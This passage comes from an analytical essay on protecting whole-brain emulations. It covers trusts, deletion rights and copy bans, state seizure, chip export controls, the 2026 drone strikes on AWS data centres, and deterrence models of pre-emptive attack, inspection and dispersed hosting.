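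Hiring an agency requires emulations to have money, and Chomanski assumes that they earn an income. Ruth's emulation earns less than its machine time costs, so no agency would want it as a customer. He suggests that if an emulation is the same person as the human, people could sign contracts with an agency before being scanned. Paying in advance would have helped Ruth. A stolen copy can't contact its agency, but Chomanski hopes that agencies would find hidden laboratories themselves, perhaps by monitoring energy use, because each victim is a potential customer.

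Chomanski's proposal for emulated animals might serve stolen human emulations better. Anyone with legal standing could sue on their behalf and keep part of the damages, so the victims wouldn't have to pay for the lawsuit. Chomanski admits that such plaintiffs would profit from abuse and might want more of it. It would also be hard to collect damages from an anonymous thief.

### Machines held in trust

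A trust could protect an emulation even if the law did not recognise it as a person. Someone could set one up in their will, naming a trustee who would own the machine and have a duty to use it for the emulation's benefit. If the trustee or the company running the data centre went bankrupt, their creditors generally could not take the machine.

An ordinary trust needs a beneficiary who can go to court. Every American state makes an exception for a trust that pays for a pet's care, which a human can enforce. Many states also allow trusts for other purposes without such a beneficiary, but enforce them for only 21 years. A legislature could exempt trusts for emulations from that limit with a short amendment, which seems politically easier than creating a new class of legal person.

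The money a trust would need to run an emulation depends on the future price of computing. If running the emulation costs $1 million in the first year and the price then halves every two years, running it forever would cost about $3.4 million. If the price stayed at $1 million a year and the trust earned 3% a year after inflation, it would need about $33 million. Trusts would therefore suit rich people first, and a founder who relied on falling prices could leave an emulation without enough money to keep running.

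A trust would protect the copy it was set up for about as well under open development as under secrecy, but it would not protect the other copies. If the trustee owed machine time to every copy, a thief could exhaust the fund by making more of them. The trust would therefore have to name one copy and exclude the rest, including those that remembered setting it up.

### Rights to move and to be deleted

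A right to move would let an emulation leave a bad host. Open development helps this remedy most, because many hosts could run the same file and no developer could withhold the software. A developer of closed software could formally grant the right but make it useless by withholding the software from other hosts.

The law would need to allow enough time for a move. Sending so large a file could take more than a month, so the 30 days' notice common in rental contracts could be too short. The old host would also have to prove that it had kept no copy, which nobody knows how to do. The forum post *Avoiding the Bog of Moral Hazard for AI* discusses backups that wake up if the main copy is lost, and how sure their owners must be that this won't happen by accident. A broken connection during a move could leave two people who each believe they are the one who moved.

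A right to be deleted has the same problem of proof. If files circulate, an emulation could have its own copy deleted while strangers continued to run others. An emulation held by a torturer might badly want this right, but the torturer would be unlikely to honour it.

The law would also have to decide whether one copy could consent for another. Live Science's *Uploading the Mind* describes Sandberg's question about an emulation that volunteers for a painful or lethal experiment, expecting the experimenters to delete the suffering copy and restore a backup. The copy in pain remembers agreeing but may have changed its mind. If the law lets each running copy withdraw its consent, an employer couldn't rely on an agreement the original made for all its copies. Without that right, a person could sell their future copies into slavery before making them.

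### A ban on unauthorised copies

Governments could make it a crime to copy or run an emulation without its consent. The ban would apply no matter who owned the file, the software or the machine, so it would protect even emulations too poor to buy hardware. Hanson writes that emulations who can veto copies of themselves feel more ownership of their existence. He also thinks worldwide limits on copying would need strong surveillance, which would be hard to manage.

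If emulation software were open, people would not need the developer's permission to run it, so enforcers could not use that permission as a checkpoint. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2024), an earlier draft of Bradley and Saad's paper, lists several open platforms for brain simulation, including NEST and OpenWorm's software. None can run a person, but they show that open release is normal practice in the field.

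The Take It Down Act, a 2025 American law, shows what such a ban could achieve. It makes publishing intimate images of people without their consent a crime and requires online platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. A similar law could remove emulation files from public websites. But it would not cover someone who downloaded a file and ran it at home without publishing it, and a copy running at five times human speed would experience ten days during the 48 hours allowed for removal.

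In qntm's short story "Lena" (2021), the first man to have his brain successfully scanned loses control of the scan. Others run vast numbers of copies of him as a standard tool for research and labour.

As long as an emulation needs thousands of linked chips, police could concentrate on data centres and ignore files on private disks. The law could require data-centre operators to register each running copy and show that it consents, with unannounced interviews to check that the consent is real. However, no test exists that would let interviewers tell a contented emulation from one the host had altered to seem contented. As chips improved, emulations would eventually run on small machines outside the system. A register complete enough to find stolen copies would also let the government locate every lawful emulation that was running.

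## Seizure by states and the risk of war over emulations

Police and courts can protect a data centre from thieves, but they offer less protection from the state because they are part of it. A government that can make thieves return stolen machines can also requisition a company's machines for a war, nationalise the company or order it to switch the machines off. Property rights that protect computing power from criminals could therefore fail if the government decides that emulations matter to national security.

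The law limits seizure by the state in some countries. In 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman ordered his government to take over most American steel mills to prevent a strike, and the Supreme Court ruled that he needed authority from Congress. But Congress can give that authority, and the Defense Production Act of 1950 already lets a president make companies put defence orders ahead of other customers' orders. A data centre could therefore have to remove paying emulations to make room for the army's. Its owner might get compensation, but an emulation has no legal standing to claim any.

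A government can control a company without seizing its machines. In September 2025 the Dutch government issued an order under a 1952 law on emergency supplies that let it block decisions at Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chip maker. China stopped exports from Nexperia's Chinese factory, car makers ran short of chips, and the Dutch suspended the order in November. Nexperia makes simple, cheap chips, so a dispute over a company with the only working emulation would presumably be worse.

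Courts can also cut people off from their data without meaning to. In January 2012 American authorities shut down the file-sharing site Megaupload and froze its money. A company that had rented it 1,103 servers was left with 25 petabytes of customers' files, as much data as five to eight emulations of the size estimated earlier. The company said keeping the files cost $9,000 a day. Kyle Goodwin, who filmed school sports and had stored his videos on the site, spent years asking the court to return them, with help from the Electronic Frontier Foundation. A Dutch host wiped another 630 Megaupload servers in 2013.

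An intelligence agency could take a copy of an emulation from its host and question the copy for years without the owner knowing. According to Open Philanthropy's notes, Eckersley's employer was fighting national security letters, which the FBI uses to demand information from a company and forbid it to tell anyone. These letters cover records about customers, so the FBI would need a warrant or a surveillance order to get an emulation file, but those can also come with gag orders. Eckersley also described the third-party doctrine, under which American police can search some documents without a warrant once their owner has given them to someone else, such as a bank. An emulation's host is also a third party, though the Supreme Court narrowed the doctrine in 2018.

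### How many emulations one site could run

A server with eight H100 chips draws up to 10.2 kilowatts, or about 1.3 per chip, and cooling and networking raise this to roughly 1.4. One emulation, using the 10,000 to 40,000 chips in the running-cost estimate, would therefore draw 14 to 56 megawatts. *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*, from the research organisation Epoch AI, lists Colossus 2 as the largest operating in September, at about 946 megawatts. It could run roughly 17 to 68 emulations if it did nothing else.

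Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra, a newer chip, has 3.6 times the memory of an H100 and needs about 50% more power. If memory is the limiting factor, the same site could run up to about 2.4 times as many emulations, or 40 to 160.

Many data centres could supply the 14 to 56 megawatts needed for one emulation, but few could run dozens. The 40 million H100-equivalents forecast for the end of 2026 would draw 56 gigawatts, at 1.4 kilowatts each. They would fill only 59 sites as large as Colossus 2, and most of the chips are in smaller sites.

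A government could take over such a site in a day. The largest sites are also concentrated in a few countries. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders et al., 2025) found that the United States had about three quarters of the computing power in the AI clusters it could identify. If the same share holds for all AI chips, the American government could requisition enough to run about 1,500 of the 2,000 emulations that the whole world could run.

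Inspectors and bombers could easily find sites this large, but emulations will become harder to find as chips use less energy. After ten doublings in efficiency, the same site could run 17,000 to 69,000 emulations, and a single emulation would need 14 to 55 kilowatts, about as much as a fast charger for an electric car. The first emulations would therefore be the easiest to seize or destroy, though they would also be the least powerful. A state that expected a rival's emulations to become a threat might act while they were still in one building.

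### Controls on chips

A state can stop a rival from buying machines instead of attacking the ones it has. Since October 2022 the United States has required licences to export its most advanced AI chips to China, though the rules have changed often. In January 2025 the Biden administration extended licensing to most of the world, and in May the Trump administration withdrew that extension. In January 2026 the Commerce Department began considering licences for Nvidia's H200 case by case instead of presuming refusal. It attached conditions, including testing in the United States and a limit tied to American sales, and kept stricter rules for newer chips. An H200 has 141 gigabytes of memory, so 21,000 to 35,000 of them could hold the synapses of one emulation.

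The United States has also bargained with access to chips. According to Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*, the United Arab Emirates agreed to cut its AI ties with China and invest in American data centres in return for Nvidia chips and other technology. An emulation project in a country without its own advanced chips might have to accept similar terms, and perhaps inspection.

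Rules written for AI don't fit emulation very well, though. They mostly limit chips by their speed at the specialised arithmetic that AI models use, while an emulation depends more on memory and ordinary arithmetic. Nvidia designed its H20 chip to stay under an earlier American limit, yet the H20 has more memory than an H100 and about two thirds of its speed at ordinary 32-bit arithmetic. The American government later required licences for the H20 too, but a state that wanted to control emulation would need to write limits for that purpose.

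Smuggling matters less at this scale. In December 2025 American prosecutors described a network that had exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s. At around $30,000 each, that is about 5,000 chips, half the lowest estimate of what one emulation requires.

Export controls do much less harm than a war, but they may make the excluded country more afraid. If that country can't buy the chips and its rival has enough for 1,500 emulations, it has good reason to expect the rival to pull ahead.

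### The attacks in the Gulf

On 1 March 2026, after American and Israeli strikes on Iran, Iranian drones hit two data centres in the UAE belonging to Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud division. Another drone landed near a third, in Bahrain, and damaged it. The Uptime Institute, which certifies data centres, called this the first confirmed military attack on a cloud provider of that size, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers in the UAE*. Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026) reported that AWS confirmed the strikes and expected a long recovery.

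Iranian strikes on Amazon data centers damaged buildings and power supplies, and water from the fire-suppression systems did further harm. AP's *Iranian strikes on Amazon data centers highlight industry’s vulnerability to physical disasters* (2026) points out that the guards, fences and cameras at such sites are meant to keep out intruders and can't stop missiles.

AWS divides each region into at least three zones, each with one or more data centres, so that if one zone fails the others can keep running. The March strikes took two of the three zones in the UAE offline, and several large banks reported disruption. In Bahrain, one zone failed in March and a second in April, making the whole region unavailable. By mid-September AWS still could not restore access to Bahrain or to one of the UAE zones, according to Reuters' *Amazon’s AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers*.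 AWS had exhausted every option for recovering data that customers had not moved out of Bahrain in time. Markovic (2026), in *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain*, describes the loss as permanent in both countries.

Most of the Bahrain customers had moved their work elsewhere between the two failures, as AWS advised. An emulation's owner might not have had time to do the same. Sending the file would take 28 to 46 days at the connection speed assumed earlier, and the second zone failed between 31 and 60 days after the first strike. An emulated person whose only file was in the damaged buildings would have died. To move the file, the owner would also have had to pause the emulation during the transfer or accept a copy that was weeks out of date.

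Iran's Revolutionary Guard said it had targeted the Bahrain site because AWS ran American military work there. AWS declined to comment, according to Tom's Hardware. If the claim is true, ordinary customers lost their data because they shared a building with military work, and a civilian emulation could be killed for the same reason. The laws of war require an attacker to weigh the expected harm to civilians against the military advantage. As long as emulations are not legal persons, an attacker could count 68 of them in a building as property rather than as civilians.

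The UAE had planned a 5-gigawatt AI campus on 26 square kilometres in Abu Dhabi, with room for about 90 to 360 emulations, but sources told Reuters that the project will probably become a network of data centres across the country. In April Iran's armed forces released a video threatening the first part of the campus, with a map of what they said was its location. NDTV Profit's *UAE Rethinks Blueprint For US-Backed AI Hub Amid Iran Attack Fears* lists protections that officials are considering, including interceptors, jamming equipment, blast-resistant concrete and sites inside mountains for military data. G42, the Emirati firm leading the project, says work is going ahead as planned.

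### When fear favours striking first

Iran attacked data centres in retaliation during an existing war, but Eckersley worried that emulations could cause a war. According to Open Philanthropy's notes, he was concerned that groups of emulations with reason to fear one another would have an incentive to attack first, and that such attacks could escalate unexpectedly. The same reasoning applies to states that own emulations.

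Suppose a group believes there is a probability p that a rival will gain a decisive lead, meaning enough emulated labour to impose its will on everybody else. If that happened, the group would lose L. Attacking now would prevent this but cause the group a loss of C, including any losses from retaliation. On these assumptions, attacking is better than waiting if pL > C, or p > C/L. If L is 100 and C is 15, the threshold is 15%, so attacking is better at an estimated probability of 20% but not at 10%.

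This calculation leaves out deaths on the rival's side. Because p is only what the group believes, an attacker could follow the rule correctly and still be wrong about the lead.

Easier attacks make the problem worse. If the group can disable its rival's computers over a network, C might fall from 15 to 3, and a 3% fear would then be enough to justify an attack. The attacker could also keep the stolen computing power and use it for its own emulations. This helps explain why Eckersley and Sandberg expected emulation to be more destabilising if processor time is easy to steal. Shulman's superorganisms, whose members accept their own deletion, might also be less deterred by retaliation than a human government would be.

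Each side must also consider that the other is making the same calculation. Let r be the chance that the rival strikes first if the group waits, and K the loss from that strike. The condition for attacking becomes pL + rK > C. With p at 10%, the group previously had no reason to attack, but if K is 50, it has one once r rises above 10%. Its preparations will in turn raise the rival's estimate of the chance that the group will strike first. Thomas Schelling, in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), called this the reciprocal fear of surprise attack, and it can start a war between two groups that would both have preferred to wait.

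The first emulations would not give anyone a decisive lead. Sixty-eight of them running at five times human speed would do the work of about 340 people, which many companies could match by hiring. So an early attack would make sense only to someone who expected computing to become cheaper. It would also have to stop the rival from trying again, and bombing a data centre would not destroy the knowledge of how to build an emulation. At this stage C is probably high and the benefit of attacking is probably small, but either could change quickly if the science needed for emulation were completed after a large hardware surplus had built up.

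### What openness and secrecy do to the fear

The table applies the rule to five situations, with the loss still at 100 and the cost of attacking one rival at 15. The feared chances are invented for illustration.

| Situation | Feared chance of a decisive lead | Benefit of attacking one rival | Attack? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret project that nobody suspects | 0% | 0 | No |
| Secret project that others know about but can't see into | 20% | 20 | Yes |
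| Open development, one rival | 5% | 5 | No |
| Open development, five rivals | 3% each | 3 | No |
| Open development, and publications show one rival far ahead | 90% | 90 | Yes |

Perfect secrecy works as well as openness here, but such large purchases and power needs would make a project hard to hide. A project that is known to exist but reveals nothing is in the worst position, because its rivals have to guess how far it has got. In Sandberg's model, guessing is hardest if neuroscience is the last obstacle, because several states would by then own enough hardware to run many emulations. Counting chips or measuring power use would not reveal which of them had just solved the problem.

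Openness gives rivals better information, which can raise the risk of attack as well as lower it. If publication revealed for certain whether a rival had a decisive lead, a group that had put the chance at 20% and would have attacked under secrecy would now attack only if the lead was real, which by its own estimate is one time in five. A group that had put the chance at 10% would have left its rival alone under secrecy, but would now attack one time in ten. Revealing the truth therefore lowers the risk when suspicion is above the threshold for attacking and raises it when suspicion is below. Publishing the software as well would shrink the lead, leaving mainly the advantage in chips.

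Having more rivals reduces the benefit of attacking any one of them, but it also means more groups could attack by mistake. Attacking one of five equal rivals removes only about a fifth of the danger, so no single attack is worthwhile. However, two groups have only two possible attacks between them, one in each direction, whereas six groups have 30. If each possible attack has an independent 1% chance of happening in a year, the yearly chance of at least one attack is about 2% with two groups and 26% with six. To offset this increase, openness would have to cut the chance of an attack between any given pair by a factor of about 15.

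That is a demanding requirement, but the example probably overstates the problem, since allies rarely attack one another and small laboratories can't launch military strikes. States that care enough about emulation to fight over it are likely to suspect each other already, and openness looks safer for them. The case for secrecy is stronger when few people take the technology seriously, which is roughly the case now.

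### Inspection, shared projects and dispersed hosting

Inspection is meant to lower the feared chance p without giving anyone the software. Rivals have sometimes allowed such access in arms control. The New START treaty let the United States and Russia each carry out up to 18 inspections a year at the other's nuclear bases. If a country had 50 data centres large enough to worry about and inspectors visited 18 at random each year, they would have a 36% chance of visiting any particular one in the first year and a 74% chance within three years. But to recognise an emulation, they would need to examine the software or the traffic between chips, and the host would worry about its secrets. Inspections can also end, as they did under New START. Visits stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026.

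Eckersley thought landmine treaties were a useful guide to what limits states will accept on weapons they find tempting. According to Open Philanthropy's notes, he thought these treaties had some effect, probably about as much as a good treaty could have, though many countries had not joined. He also discussed a shutdown code for military drones that would work only if several keyholders agreed. Rival states could hold keys to one another's emulation sites in the same way, so that a majority could stop a dangerous project without bombing it. The system could save every running emulation before shutting down. Eckersley noted that someone could steal the keys, and that a drone's operator could defeat the mechanism by shorting a fuse or wrapping the antenna in foil. A data centre's operator would have more time and better tools to disable such a mechanism.

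A shared international project would address the fear of a hidden lead by giving all its members the technology at the same time. The United States proposed something like this for atomic energy in 1946. Its Baruch Plan would have put the dangerous facilities under an international authority, but the Soviet Union refused, partly because the Americans would have kept their bombs until the system was in place. Emulation would be easier in this respect because no state has it yet. Scanning a human brain is also expensive enough that states might want to share the cost.

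Such projects can be slow, and politics interrupts them. Seven partners signed the agreement for ITER, the fusion reactor in France, in 2006, and the project's managers now expect to start research operations in 2034. Russia stayed in ITER after invading Ukraine, while CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, ended its cooperation with Russia in 2024. A shared emulation project would also have to be located in some country, which could seize it. Members could each keep a copy of the software and hold part of the key to the stored files, so that a government that seized the building would get those files only in encrypted form, though it would still get whatever was running. Each member could also use its copy, and staff trained at the others' expense, to start a secret project at home.

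Dispersed hosting lowers s, the chance that an attack succeeds. The condition for striking becomes spL > C. With a 20% fear and an 80% chance of destroying any one site, attacking a rival with a single site is worth 0.8 × 20, or 16, which just exceeds the cost of 15. If the rival has two sites and either would preserve its lead, the attacker must destroy both. Its chance of doing so is 64% if the two attempts are independent, so the benefit falls to 12.8 and attacking is no longer worthwhile. The second site would probably raise the attacker's costs as well.

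The sites need to be far apart, as events in the Gulf showed. AWS puts the zones of a region within 100 kilometres of each other, which is close enough for one enemy to hit several. A single emulation could perhaps run across two such zones, since a signal takes about half a millisecond to travel through 100 kilometres of fibre, but losing either zone would stop it. It makes more sense to run each emulation in one place and keep recent backups on another continent.

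Dispersal can also undo the benefits of inspection. If some of the sites are secret, the rival may assume there are more, and its fear might rise from 20% to 30%. Attacking both known sites is then worth 0.64 × 30, or 19.2, so the rival again has a reason to strike. A state that disperses its emulations for safety would therefore do better to declare the sites and let inspectors in, even though this gives an enemy a list of targets.

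Spreading sites across several countries would protect emulations against seizure too, because no single government could take them all. But every government with an emulation on its territory would have a chance to copy it secretly. If five governments each have an independent 5% chance of doing so, the chance that at least one does is about 23%. Encrypted backups reduce this risk, but anyone who needs to run a copy abroad has to trust both the host and the state that can give the host orders.
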